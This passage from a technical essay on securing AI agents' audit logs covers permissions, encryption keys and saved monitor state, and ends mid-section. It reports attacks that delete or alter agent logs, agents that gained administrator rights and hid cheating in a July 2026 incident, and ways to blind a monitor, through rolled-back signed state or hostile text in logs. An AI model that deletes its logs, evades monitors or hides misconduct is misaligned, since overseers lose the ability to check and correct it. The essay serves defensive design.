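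NemoClaw's failure is the most surprising, because it was the only one of the four that the researchers credited with even partial log protection. Nanobot probably resisted because they had switched on its sandbox, which limits the files that tools can reach. Changing the model made little difference. When they repeated the session-log test on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models, the attack succeeded in five of the six combinations, including both with GPT-5.5. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three tries, which seems fair because a real attacker can also try again.

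Pirch and colleagues recommend giving only the harness write access and using append-only or tamper-evident storage. They did not build and attack such a log, so their results are good evidence about unprotected logs but provide little evidence of how well these protections would work.

### Append-only files, write-once storage and who can lift the lock

Ordinary file permissions are too coarse for a log, because permission to write to a file normally includes permission to overwrite or empty it. On Linux, an administrator can make the file append-only with the command "chattr +a". The kernel then lets programs add text at the end of the file but blocks them from overwriting, shortening, renaming or deleting it. A hijacked harness could still add a false e7, but it couldn't change or delete e2.

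Write-once storage goes further and prevents any change to stored data, either because the medium physically can't be rewritten or because the storage service locks the data until a set date. It matters who can switch off any of these protections.

| Protection | What it blocks | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Access from other accounts | The file's owner or the machine's administrator |
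| Append-only attribute | Overwriting, shortening and deleting | The machine's administrator |
| Mandatory access control (rules that a file's owner can't change) | Any program that the rules don't allow | Whoever administers the rules |
| Separate log server | Everything from the agent's machine except new entries | The server's administrator |
| Write-once lock with an override | Changes and deletion until a set date | Anyone with the override permission |
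| Write-once lock without an override | Changes and deletion until a set date | Nobody inside the firm |

An append-only file on the agent's own machine is only as safe as the administrator account. An agent that gained administrator rights, as some did in the July 2026 incident, could remove the append-only attribute with one command. The firm should send each entry to a separate server as soon as the event happens. An hourly copy would leave up to an hour of entries unprotected, as an hourly checkpoint would.

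An override on a write-once lock lets the firm delete a file stored by mistake, but it also lets an intruder who obtains the override permission delete the log. Without an override, the file stays until the lock expires. If the harness accidentally logged the agent's mail password, for example, the firm couldn't remove the entry and would have to change the password. Even with a strict lock, the log could be lost if the firm closed its storage account or someone destroyed the device, but a second copy with another provider would survive either event.

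An attacker who controls the harness could also abuse its permission to append by filling the disk with millions of meaningless entries, which would leave the recorder no room for e6. A limit on how much each sender can write per hour would help, provided the system raises an alarm when a sender reaches it.

### A permission matrix

The matrix shows one way to divide the powers over the six entries. The recorder here is a separate program on its own machine that receives events from the harness and writes them to the log. The key holder controls the keys to the encrypted payloads.

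| Role | Append | Read record | Read payload | Change retention | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | No | No | No | No |
| Harness | No, only submits events | No | No | No | No |
| Recorder | Yes | Latest entry, to link the next one | Only as it arrives | No | No |
| Monitor | No | Yes | Entries that a fixed rule selects | No | No |
| Incident responder | No | Yes | For an open case, until a set time | Can extend, not shorten | No |
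| Auditor | No | Yes, for the audited period | Chosen entries | No | No |
| Administrator | No | Yes, as a result of running the storage | Encrypted text only | With the key holder's approval | Expired entries, with the key holder's approval |
| Key holder | No | No | No, only releases keys | Approves or refuses | Approves or refuses |

Neither the administrator, who has the encrypted forecast, nor the key holder can read the forecast alone. Together they could read everything, so they shouldn't be the same person or report to the same manager. A small firm can't fill eight separate roles, but it could let one person act as both incident responder and operator of the monitor, since both jobs mainly involve reading, and ask its outside accountant to hold the keys.

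The matrix protects only what reaches the log, so the firm still needs the mail gateway's record to find an omission.

It also has no row for r.mora, whose account appears in e6. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest an agent's actions afterwards, which is hard for someone who can't see what the log attributes to them. The firm could let each employee read the records that name their own account, without the payloads. Employees could then also alert the firm to approvals they never gave.

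### What NIST requires, and what it has yet to write for agents

Much of this is old practice. Control AU-9 in SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls, covers log protection. STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information* reproduces the control, which requires organisations to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when they detect any of these. It applies to low, moderate and high impact systems. Audit information includes the log's settings, so an intruder who turns off the recording of emails violates the control even if they change no entries.

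The catalogue also includes stricter versions of AU-9, called enhancements, and Open Security Architecture lists seven of them. According to that list, limiting log management to selected privileged users applies at the moderate and high levels, while storage on a physically different system and cryptographic protection apply only at the high level. No level requires write-once hardware, though an organisation can choose to use it. A firm that rated its document agent's system as low-impact might therefore meet AU-9 with file permissions alone, but the deletion tests suggest that this would be a poor choice.

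An older wording in Tenable's *Access by Subset of Privileged Users* justifies separating duties on the grounds that privileged users under audit may inhibit the audit or alter its records. This wording was meant for human administrators, but it also describes an agent with broad access to its own machine. The Canadian version in myctrl.tools' *AU-9(6) Protection Of Audit Information* would limit some privileged users to read-only access so that they can't delete records to hide malicious activity.

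Another enhancement requires two authorised people to approve the movement or deletion of audit information. In *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, NIST suggests rotating this duty among staff to make collusion harder. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025) includes both dual authorisation and read-only access, so at least one large agency considers them workable in principle.

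Agents can weaken dual authorisation by impersonating the approvers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two leaders of its work on agent identity, warns that agents running under a person's local account can impersonate that person. If both approvers use such agents, one hijacked agent can give one of the two approvals, and two can delete the log with no human involved. The post also warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. The firm should therefore keep approval accounts off machines where agents run, and keep deletion requests rare enough that approvers still consider each one.

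NIST has no equivalent of AU-9 for agent logs yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, asks how agents can log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". This wording implies that the agent does the logging, which the matrix rules out. The paper also proposes linking each action to the identity of the agent that took it and tracking where prompts and data came from. It sets no rules about who may read or delete the records.

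In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that the demonstration project is still planned. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), NIST still invites comments and promises practical guidelines later. In responses to a separate NIST request, Partnership on AI, Splunk and the research centre CSET all call standards for logging and observing agents underdeveloped, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

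### Reading the log is a risk of its own

An intact log can still leak the forecast. In another of Pirch and colleagues' tests, one user told the agent a secret and a different user asked for it. All four agents disclosed it. When GPT-5.5 replaced the original model, IronClaw retrieved the secret but returned only a redacted version, so the model's judgement was the only barrier to full disclosure.

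Logs can also contain passwords. NIST warns that people often leave access keys and tokens unprotected in logs, where anyone who finds them can use them. If e6 contained the agent's mail password, anyone with read access to the log could send email as the agent. The mail gateway would record those emails under the agent's account, so the second record would also be misleading about what the agent did. The recorder should remove passwords before it writes an entry.

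The firm can grant access to the remaining sensitive text for one purpose and a limited time. A responder investigating Thursday's leak would request e2 to e6, name the case and receive access for four hours. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking an agent's authority at each action instead of relying on a broad credential it received at the start. The same rule suits people reading logs. If the firm closes the case after one hour, the next attempt to open e2 should fail even though three hours remain.

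Software can enforce the time limit, but it can't check why someone is reading. A responder with a valid case could open e2 out of curiosity or to trade on the forecast. The firm should record who opened which entry, when and for which case, and store this access log where those readers can't change it. Someone has to review the access log, and the firm should record the reviewer's reading too. Because the access log doesn't need to contain payloads, the firm can show it to more people than the main log, including the auditor.

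A search assistant that can read every payload can bypass all of these controls. If an employee without that permission asks it what the agent read on Monday, the assistant may answer from payloads the employee cannot open. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The assistant should search only the entries that the employee could open directly.

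### Agents and models as readers

If the document agent could read its own log, it could explain to a user why it sent the report, or resume an interrupted task without repeating e6. But it would also see what the firm records and, if the log includes the monitor's verdicts, what the monitor misses. An agent that wanted to hide its cheating, as many did in the July incident, could learn from earlier alarms how to avoid setting off another.

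The harness can provide most of the benefits by giving the agent a separate working history of its own session. This copy would leave out other users' data, audit selections and the monitor's findings, and the firm could delete it when the task ends. If the agent altered the copy, it might make mistakes in its work, but the audit log would stay the same.

A monitor based on a language model has to read the log, including any hostile text in it. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and prevent anything stored there from running as code. Pirch and colleagues point out that no widely adopted equivalent exists for language models, which can't reliably separate data from instructions. It is worth putting log entries in quotation marks and telling the monitor to ignore any instructions in them, but the firm can't rely on this.

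The firm can instead limit what a misled monitor is able to do:

- It gets no tools, network connection or permission to change the log.
- It reads each case in a fresh context, so that hostile text in one can't affect the next.
- It returns a verdict from a fixed list and the numbers of the entries it relied on.
- Ordinary code checks that those entries exist and decides whether to alert a person.

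If e2 contained an instruction to forward the forecast and delete the log, this monitor could do neither, but it could still return the wrong verdict. A simple rule outside the model, such as requiring a person to review every external email that draws on a confidential file, would catch e6 even if the monitor classified it as harmless.

### Showing an auditor e6 alone

An auditor who doubts the approval in e6 doesn't need to see the forecast. Bindschaedler and colleagues handle such cases with a hierarchy of encryption keys. They derive the keys with HKDF, a standard function that turns a secret and a label into a new key. Anyone with the secret can repeat the calculation, but, like a hash, it is impractical to reverse.

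Suppose that Monday's three entries form epoch 1 and Thursday's three form epoch 2. The keys for Thursday are:

- epoch key K2 = HKDF(master secret, "epoch 2")
- event keys k4 = HKDF(K2, "e4"), k5 = HKDF(K2, "e5") and k6 = HKDF(K2, "e6")

The recorder encrypts each payload with its own event key. To disclose e6, the firm sends the auditor k6, the encrypted payload, the small record of e6 and its Merkle proof. She then takes three steps:

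1. She decrypts the payload with k6.
2. She hashes the decrypted text and compares it with the payload hash in the record.
3. She uses the Merkle proof to check the record against the outside anchor.

If everything matches, she knows this is the text the recorder committed to on Thursday. She can't compute K2, k4 or k5 from k6. An auditor who only needs to know that e6 existed can skip to step 3 and never see its contents, though the record itself shows the tool's name and the time.

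| Key disclosed | Payloads it opens |
|---|---|
| k6 | e6 |
| K2 | e4, e5 and e6 |
| Master secret | All six entries, and everything else encrypted under it |

Anyone who has K2 can decrypt the whole epoch because the event labels are not secret. They can put "e4" and "e5" into the same function to get the other two keys. With the hundred-event epochs that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested, one epoch key decrypts a hundred payloads. An auditor who needs three events from three different epochs could then read three hundred payloads if given epoch keys, instead of the three that event keys would disclose.

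The researchers acknowledge that this protects privacy only while the two sides cooperate. A court that doesn't trust the firm's selection can order it to hand over K2. The firm could limit how much each key exposes by using a separate one for each session or even each task, whatever the size of its anchoring epochs, but a court could also demand the master secret. For future work, the researchers suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that an event complied with a policy without revealing the event's payload.

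Even e6 alone reveals more than the auditor needs, because its payload is the full email with the report attached. Field-level encryption would add a key for each field, such as k6-recipient = HKDF(k6, "recipient"), and a separate hash for each field, so that she could check the recipient and the approval without opening the attachment. Each field should also include a random value before it is hashed. Otherwise, if the approval field can only be "approved" or "refused", anyone who sees its hash can hash both words and see which one matches. Any short payload that a reader could guess needs the same protection.

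The protection from the key hierarchy also depends on where the master secret is kept. If the recorder holds it, an intruder on that machine can derive every key ever used. The key holder could instead send the recorder only the current epoch key, which the recorder deletes when the epoch ends. An intruder on Thursday would then get K2 but not K1, and the forecast in e2 would stay encrypted. Bindschaedler and colleagues' experiments did not cover key disclosure, so this part of the design still needs testing.

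### Access in an emergency, and access for outsiders

Tight access control can lock out the people who need the log most. Suppose the recipient of e6 publishes one of the revenue figures on Thursday evening. The incident responder must find out what else was in the report, but the key holder is on a plane. The Aerospace Corporation's *AU-9(5)* links dual authorisation to a rule for spacecraft control that requires two authorised people to be present for every action. A firm that applied this rule to reading logs might be unable to read them all evening.

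Many organisations deal with this through emergency access that works immediately but leaves a record. In the example, an automated key service could follow these steps:

1. The responder signs in personally, lists the entries and gives a reason.
2. The service writes the request to the log and sends a copy to the auditor.
3. Only then does it decrypt the entries in a viewer that closes after four hours.
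4. It alerts the key holder and a manager outside the responder's team.
5. One of them reviews the access on the next working day.

The order of the second and third steps matters because, if the service decrypted first, an intruder could read the forecast and cut the connection before any record existed. Using the viewer is also better than sending the responder k6, because a copied key never expires. Neither prevents the responder from photographing the screen.

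Emergency access should let staff read and copy records but not delete them. A responder investigating a leaked forecast has no reason to delete anything. NIST waives dual authorisation when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response, but such a leak is unlikely to qualify. The firm should also count how often staff use the emergency route, because weekly use would mean that the normal procedure is too slow or the reviews are too lenient.

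This arrangement gives up some prevention, because someone who steals the responder's account can read the forecast and the firm finds out only afterwards. Supporters of access control complain that a checkpoint can't restore a deleted log, and an access record similarly can't undo the disclosure of the figures.

The keys also need protection against loss. If the only copy of the master secret disappears, the firm can never read the payloads again. It could split the secret into five shares, each held by a different person, so that any three can rebuild it. The firm could then recover the secret even if two people lost their shares, and two dishonest holders couldn't read anything on their own.

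The greater danger for outsiders is that the firm uses confidentiality as an excuse to withhold evidence. It may also choose which records outsiders see, as OpenAI at first did for METR. The firm in the example can reduce both risks by giving the auditor all the records from the start and keeping only the payloads closed. She would know that e2 exists, when the agent made the entry and which tool it used. If the firm refused to open e2's payload, she could name the missing evidence in her findings.

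Encryption and outside anchors can't make the firm hand over a payload or a key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that this requires a separate agreement on storage and disclosure between the firm and its counterparties or regulator. The parties should sign it before an incident, while neither knows whom e2 will embarrass. The agreement could require the firm to give a copy of the encrypted payloads and three of the five key shares to outsiders who don't answer to it, so that they could open the disputed entries even if the firm refused. But those three people could also read everything else, so the parties would need to choose them as carefully as the administrators.

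## Whether a monitor should remember across sessions: lineage graphs and saved state

Good access control keeps Monday's records intact and private, but the firm must still decide whether its monitor should use them on Thursday. The monitor needs at least a label on the note to recognise the figures as confidential, and it needs the whole path from e2 to e6 to explain the leak. Some researchers therefore want the monitor to save its lineage graph when a session ends and load it when the next one begins.

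The objection to saving a monitor's state between sessions is that an intruder could alter it before the monitor uses it again. A saved lineage graph is also worth stealing because it shows where every piece of confidential data went. On this view, a monitor should keep what it needs during a session and delete it when the session ends.

Lineage seems to be much less common in practice than plain logging. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that production systems mostly treat auditing as a kind of logging, in which engineers tag a log stream for compliance. Such a log could contain all six entries without the "derived from" column. Researchers have also paid more attention to other problems. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep state between tasks, of which 269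 dealt with retrieving stored state, 153 with its provenance and 88 with auditing it. The review searched specifically for work on governance, so it probably overstates the shares for provenance and auditing.

### How a label gets from Monday to Thursday

Cai and colleagues' tool, NeuroTaint, treats some of the agent's tools as sources, whose results need tracking, and others as sinks, which can do harm, for example by sending email. The firm sets both lists. The paper is mainly about hostile text, so its sample settings list web searches, incoming email and memory as sources. The firm would have to add the planning folder, or the forecast would never get a label.

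Besides its label and confidence score, each edge in the graph records which kind of check produced it. The table follows one label, F, through the log.

| Entry | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| e2 | Adds a node for the file read, gives the forecast label F and appends a random marker to its text |
| e3 | Adds a node for the memory write and stores F in the note's metadata; saves the graph and all labels to disk when the session ends |
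| e4 | Reloads the graph, finds F on the note and reconnects the note to e2 |
| e5 | Compares the draft with the forecast, if the firm listed report writing as a sink |
| e6 | Compares the email with the forecast and, if they match, reports the path from e2 |

Loading the note in e4 raises no alarm, because agents often have good reasons to reload confidential notes. The tool waits for a sink, then compares its arguments with every source whose label has reached it. It starts with the cheapest check:

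1. It looks for the random marker, which shows that the agent copied that part of the text exactly.
2. It measures overlapping wording. An overlap of 15% of the shorter text is normally enough.
3. It compares meaning, using a small model that turns similar sentences into similar lists of numbers.
4. It repeats the comparison of meaning with the source cut into pieces, so that one relevant paragraph doesn't get lost in a long document.

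If all four find nothing, the tool asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if it had read a neutral placeholder instead of the forecast. A "no" suggests that the forecast influenced the call even though none of its text appears in it. This could catch an agent that read about falling revenue and emailed a supplier to cancel an order.

In the example, the marker would probably disappear in e3, where the agent saves only the main figures. The other checks compare text, so the monitor has to read the attached report itself, not just its fingerprint. It also needs the forecast again on Thursday, so the saved state must contain Monday's confidential text or point to a copy the monitor can open.

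The tool audits a run after it has finished. It could flag e6 on Thursday evening, but by then the email would have left the firm.

### What NeuroTaint caught and missed

The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, data from the source should reach or influence the sink. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini. A scenario counted as flagged if the tool flagged at least three of five runs. For comparison, they tested FIDES, an earlier system that tracks labels within a session but doesn't save them.

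| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a real flow | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Of these, flows across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No flow, but output on a similar topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| All others with no flow | 186 | 2 | 97 |

The second row is the best evidence that saved lineage finds delayed leaks, but it overstates the benefit of saving because FIDES also lacks NeuroTaint's comparisons of meaning. With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 98%. The researchers also adapted the same scenario templates to each framework, so the cases are less varied than separately written ones would be. The tool's detection rate was lowest on Mem0, the memory library they used for the forecast scenario, where it found 7 of 10 flows.

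The false alarms would matter more to the firm in the example. NeuroTaint flagged every scenario in which the output merely resembled the source, so it might also flag an operations report that took its revenue figures from a public filing. If one outgoing report in a hundred contained confidential data, only about one alarm in ten would be correct at the benchmark's overall rates (94% of real flows caught and 8% of clean cases flagged).

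The false-alarm rate may also be an underestimate. The usual threshold for similar meaning was 0.60, but the paper says that "safe-control policies" used 0.95. If the clean scenarios used the higher threshold, the tool was harder to trigger in the cases where any alarm would be false.

When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, the share of flows found fell from 94% to 55%. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models stop some flows before they reach a sink. This is plausible, but they labelled each scenario by what should happen in it, so the figures don't show whether the model prevented a flow or the tool missed it.

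### State that ends with the session

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between agents and their tools and checks every click or call before it runs. The program converts each one to a record in a common format, listing the session, agent, channel, action type, target, payload, provenance, context and time. It can then allow the action, deny it, rewrite it or send it for further review.

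The program bases its decisions partly on its memory of the session. When a tool returns a sensitive value, the program stores the value and its source, then looks for that value in later actions, including those by other agents. Its fixed rules use only what the program observed, not the agent's account of where data came from. This enforcement layer holds the policy state outside the agents and remembers values for one session.

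Suppose the forecast puts revenue at 41.7 million dollars. The program records this figure in e2 and detects it again when the agent tries to save the note in e3. If a rule forbids confidential figures in memory, the program blocks the note and prevents the leak. Without that rule, the agent saves the note, and the program loses its record of the figure when the session ends. On Thursday the program records the agent reading 41.7 million from memory and emailing it, but can't connect the figure to the forecast. The firm could require a review of every external email that uses anything from memory. That would catch e6, but it would also flag every harmless report based on a note.

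A monitor that forgets between sessions can't carry a planted label or a slowly shifting baseline into the next one. Chen and colleagues don't present the session limit as a defence against such corrupted state. The argument draws more support from Ding and colleagues, who point out that poisoned memory can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. They also cite work on agents whose confirmation steps weaken gradually through routine use.

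In a controlled set of 300 cases, OpenAgentFlow blocked all 158 ordinary leaks between applications or tools and none of the 112 ordinary harmless actions. On the 20 hard cases, it missed eight of ten disguised values and blocked all ten harmless values that looked sensitive, such as order numbers and room codes. On a public benchmark of 1,220 recorded tool calls, it stopped 340 of 352 unsafe calls and interfered with 17 of 868 safe ones. However, each of those calls ran in its own session, and the benchmark mainly tested how well models judged a single action when given its history. None of these results shows how the system would handle e6.

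The researchers also tested AgentSpec, a rule checker developed by others, in two versions with the same rules. One received only the current action, while the other also received earlier actions in the session.

| Test set | What AgentSpec saw | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 controlled cases | Current action | 0% | 0% |
| 300 controlled cases | Current action and session history | 94% | 9% |
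| 200 threat cases | Current action | 17% | 0% |
| 200 threat cases | Current action and session history | 95% | 23% |

This is the cleanest evidence on memory in either paper, because only the history changed. It supports remembering within a session but also shows that remembering increases false alarms. The benefit probably extends across sessions, since a leak works the same way whether the agent waits three minutes or three days.

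Even within a session, OpenAgentFlow can't detect actions that bypass its checkpoints, and it can miss a value that the agent rewords. For example, if the agent wrote in the report that revenue would rise by a sixth, without giving the 41.7 million figure, OpenAgentFlow would have no number to match. In a separate test of how well it tracks sources, it passed 19 of 20 cases. Five of those cases contained disguised sensitive values for which the expected answer was "allow", so the test counted letting them through as a success.

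### How a stored graph goes wrong

Saving lineage helps only if the graph is still right on Thursday. The table shows four ways it could be wrong.

| Fault | In the example | Does a signature reveal it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing edge | The note has no link to the forecast | No, if the edge was missing before signing | Treating data of unknown origin as confidential |
| False parent | The note appears to come from a public summary | Only if someone added the parent after signing | Marking which edges are guesses; a second record |
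| Lost label | The memory software drops the note's metadata | Only if the signature covers the label too | Refusing to load notes without a valid label |
| Old state restored | A graph from before e2 replaces Monday evening's | No | A version counter or an outside checkpoint |

Ciyan Ouyang and Rui Hou designed *MemLineage* to store a list of parents with every note and to sign the list together with the text. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1, which estimates how strongly it influenced the new note. Each note also has a level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from an external source). If w(p, c) is the weight of parent p in new note c, and τ is a threshold that the firm chooses, the rule is:

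level(c) = the highest level(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

The rule tracks untrusted content. The design doesn't cover secrecy, but the rule would work the same way for a "confidential" label. The danger is that a note loses its label when its parent's weight falls below the threshold. Suppose the agent writes a new note every week from last week's note. In one test, Ouyang and Hou set the first weight at 0.90 and multiplied it by 0.7 at each step, which gives 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. The design treats a note as trusted if it has no parent that meets the threshold, so every later note based on it also looks trusted.

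They recommend a threshold of 0.10 or lower for five-step chains. They chose the weights themselves, so the test doesn't measure how fast influence fades in real notes.

An attacker can also try to remove an edge. If a language model estimates the weights, the attacker could hide a line in the source saying that the document had no influence. *MemLineage* passes the text to this model as quoted data and cuts each candidate parent to 2,000 characters, but the cut would leave out a revenue figure on the third page of the forecast. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker might still suppress an edge. They suggest that firms could mark notes without a strong parent as untrusted, though this would cause more false alarms. This seems the better default for external email.

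False parents can arise without an attacker. By default, the software connects a new note to whatever the agent retrieved most recently. If the agent retrieved the forecast, looked up a list of public holidays, and then wrote the note, the software would make the holiday list the candidate parent. The program can avoid this by naming the parents itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording whether each check on a transfer of data used fixed code or a model, so that a reader could see which edges depend on a model's judgement.

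Software can easily lose labels when it merges, shortens or exports notes. Ding and colleagues describe a test by Kwon (2026) in which agents' memories kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source. The agents could no longer correct the error and did worse than agents with no memory. Writing the source first fixed the problem.

Signatures alone did little against content the agent had rewritten. In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, checking signatures stopped one of three kinds of memory attack, and adding lineage stopped all three. The other two had passed the signature check because the harmful note carried the agent's own valid signature. In a two-session test with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent sent the unwanted email in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with lineage. These samples are small, and the test didn't include an attacker who altered the stored graph.

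### An old state with a valid signature

Suppose the monitor saves and signs two versions of its graph on Monday. It saves version 11 at noon, before the agent opens the forecast, and version 12 in the evening, after the agent has saved the note. On Wednesday, an insider copies version 11 over version 12.

When Thursday's session starts, the monitor finds a valid signature, because it did sign exactly those bytes. The note is still in the agent's memory, but the graph contains neither the forecast nor the label, and e6 passes. The insider needed no key, because a signature proves who produced a state but not that it is the latest one. The date in the file doesn't prove that either, since the latest state would also be dated Monday if the monitor had last run that day.

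An administrator could cause the same problem by restoring a backup after a disk failure.

One remedy is to include a version number in the signed state and keep the latest number where nobody can lower it, such as in a security chip with a counter that only goes up. On Thursday the counter is at 12 but the file is version 11, so the monitor rejects it. If the counter were on the same disk, restoring the backup would set it back to 11 too.

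The monitor should write the file before it raises the counter, because it may crash between the two steps. If it raises the counter to 12 first and crashes before writing the file, version 11 is the newest state but looks like a rollback. If it writes the file first, it may find a file numbered 12 and a counter at 11 after a crash, and it can accept the file and raise the counter. Until it raises the counter, an insider could still substitute version 11.

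Two different states could have the same version number if someone ran two copies of the monitor, so the number alone isn't enough to tell them apart. A checkpoint held by the auditor solves this. At the end of each session, the monitor sends the auditor the version number and a hash of the state, and it retrieves both before it loads anything. If it sent them only once a night, someone could tamper with the state between sessions on the same day without being detected.

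*MemLineage* checks every note against the latest root of a Merkle log, which detects notes that were never added to the log. But if someone restored the notes, the log and the root from the same backup, they would match and pass the check. Ouyang and Hou assume that attackers can't alter the host program, and Cai and colleagues assume that attackers have no access to the agent's machine. Neither paper reports a test of this attack.

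Two checks that take less work could catch a careless insider. In NeuroTaint, the note carries its own copy of label F, so a graph that doesn't contain F must be out of date or damaged. The record format in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes the identifier of the memory snapshot behind each action. If the firm gave the monitor's state an identifier too, Monday's last record would list version 12 and Thursday's would list version 11. Anyone who compared the two would see that the version number had gone down.

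The firm still needs a legitimate way to restore an earlier version, for example after it discovers a poisoned note. It could require a signed order that names both versions and send a copy to the auditor. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed cover rollback, and none reports how well recovery worked or what resources it took.

### When the edge is the secret

Suppose a competitor gets hold of the operations report, which gives revenue of 41.7 million. The competitor can't tell whether the figure is a target, an analyst's estimate or a guess, but assumes that the firm has an internal forecast, as most firms do. If the competitor then saw an edge in the lineage graph from the forecast to the report, it would learn that 41.7 million is the firm's real expectation, without opening the forecast.

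Braun, Shinnar and Seltzer (2008) conclude in *Securing Provenance* that provenance needs its own access rules, separate from those for the data. For example, an employee may be allowed to read a performance review but not to learn which colleagues contributed to it. In other cases, the data is secret but its history is harmless.

Encrypting the payloads doesn't hide the edges of the lineage graph. If the small records that the firm shows its auditor include the "derived from" column, she can see which files were used in which emails without decrypting any payload. Even without file names, a sudden run of edges from the legal department's folder to a bank's address would suggest that a deal was under way.

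Signatures can make this worse. In *MemLineage*, the signature covers the list of parents, so anyone who checks it needs to see that list. The identifiers on the list also contain each parent's creation time. The firm could instead sign a hash of the parent list combined with a random value. An outsider could then verify the note without seeing its parents, and the firm could show the list to an investigator who needs it.

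Hasan, Sion and Winslett (2009) combined integrity and secrecy in a similar way in *The Case of the Fake Picasso*. As a document passes through a series of editors, each editor signs a record linked to the previous one and encrypts the details of the change for chosen auditors. Other auditors can check that the chain is intact without reading those details. Keeping these records slowed typical workloads by 1% to 13%. A lineage graph needs more than a chain, because a report may have a dozen parents and its entry must commit to all of them.

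### Detection, spreading labels and a breach

Besides saving the whole graph or none of it, the firm could save a short label with each note, such as "confidential, from the planning folder", and discard the rest.

| | Full graph saved | Label saved with each note | Nothing saved after the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it link e6 to confidential data? | Yes, with the full path | Yes, but not the full path | No, unless a broad rule covers all memory |
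| Main cause of false alarms | Labels that spread; similar topics | Labels that spread, with no source text to compare | Broad rules; values that look sensitive |
| What a thief gets from the monitor | Edges, labels and possibly source text from many sessions | Labels on current notes | One session's values |

Saved lineage has the stronger case on detection. Limiting the monitor's memory doesn't limit the agent's, which weakens the argument for forgetting. The note with the 41.7 million stays in the agent's memory whatever the monitor does, and without a label nobody recognises the figure as confidential. Forgetting makes more sense if the agent forgets too. *MemLineage* includes a test in which the second session couldn't recall any notes, and this stopped the attack. Blocking recall would also stop the agent from using Monday's figures in a legitimate internal report.

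False alarms are a reason to keep a monitor's memory short, because labels spread from note to note. Suppose 1% of notes are confidential and each new note draws on five random notes from the previous batch. If every parent passes on its label, 5% of the next batch will be labelled confidential, then 22%, 72% and 99.8%. After four rounds, the monitor can no longer use the label to distinguish between notes. Real agents don't choose notes at random, so labels would usually spread more slowly, but *MemLineage* does have a setting that passes on every label, and its main results use it. Raising the threshold for passing on a label slows the spread but loses more true labels.

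Labels can also remain after the information is no longer secret. Once the firm publishes its results, the 41.7 million figure is public, but every note derived from the forecast still carries the label. Someone has to be able to remove it, and the firm should record who does, since an insider could also remove labels from information that is still secret.

If the monitor saves no state between sessions, a thief who breaches it can take less from it. The difference is smaller if the firm also keeps an audit log with full payloads, since the thief could find the forecast there. In that case, the saved graph would mainly give the thief a map of which documents matter and where their contents went.

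For most firms, the best compromise seems to be a signed label on each note, with a version check and a cautious default for unlabeled notes. This would flag e6 for review without keeping a second copy of the forecast. An investigator could rebuild the rest of the path from the audit log if it still holds Monday's entries.

### A test that would decide

Cai et al. and Chen et al. tested different detectors on different tasks, so we can't use their scores to decide how long a monitor should remember. Existing benchmarks don't help much either, since Ding et al. found none that combined real actions, a privacy boundary and recovery from bad memory.

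A better test would run the same agent and detector for several weeks and change only what the monitor saves. The researchers would give the same tasks to each of the three designs in the table and to a fourth group, in which they would wipe the agent's memory as well. They would plant leaks within one session, after three days, and after several rewrites, and mix these with harmless reports on the same subjects. Halfway through, a separate team would delete edges, strip labels and restore old states.

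The researchers should measure how many leaks the monitor stopped before anything left the firm, how many false alarms it raised, and how many confidential figures the attacking team could recover from the monitor's files that weren't already in the log or the agent's memory. They should count false alarms in the last week, because labels have had little time to spread in the first. To reliably distinguish a 93% detection rate from an 80% one, they would need about a hundred delayed leaks for each design, more than three times as many as Cai and colleagues had.

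If labels on notes stopped nearly as many leaks as the full graph, the firm would have little reason to save the graph. If the labels failed mainly after several rewrites, saving the graph might be worth the risks for agents that keep rewriting their notes. If staff were ignoring most alarms from both methods by the last week, the firm would do better to shorten the agent's memory.

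## How long to keep the records: retention against exposure

An investigator can trace e6 back to the forecast only while the log still holds Monday's entries. Suppose the firm deletes entries after 30 days and somebody reports the leak 28 days after Thursday's email. The log still contains e6, but the firm has already deleted e2 and e3, which would now be 31 days old. Deleting by age removes the record of a leak's source before the record of the leak itself, and the gap grows with the time between the agent's steps. If the agent had loaded a six-month-old note on Thursday, even a 90-day log would have lost the record of the note's origin before the agent sent the email.

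Keeping everything for years would avoid this, but stored records can do harm if somebody steals or misuses them, or if a court orders the firm to hand them over. This potential harm, called exposure, grows with every day of logs the firm keeps.

### An incident that reached the victim after 84 days

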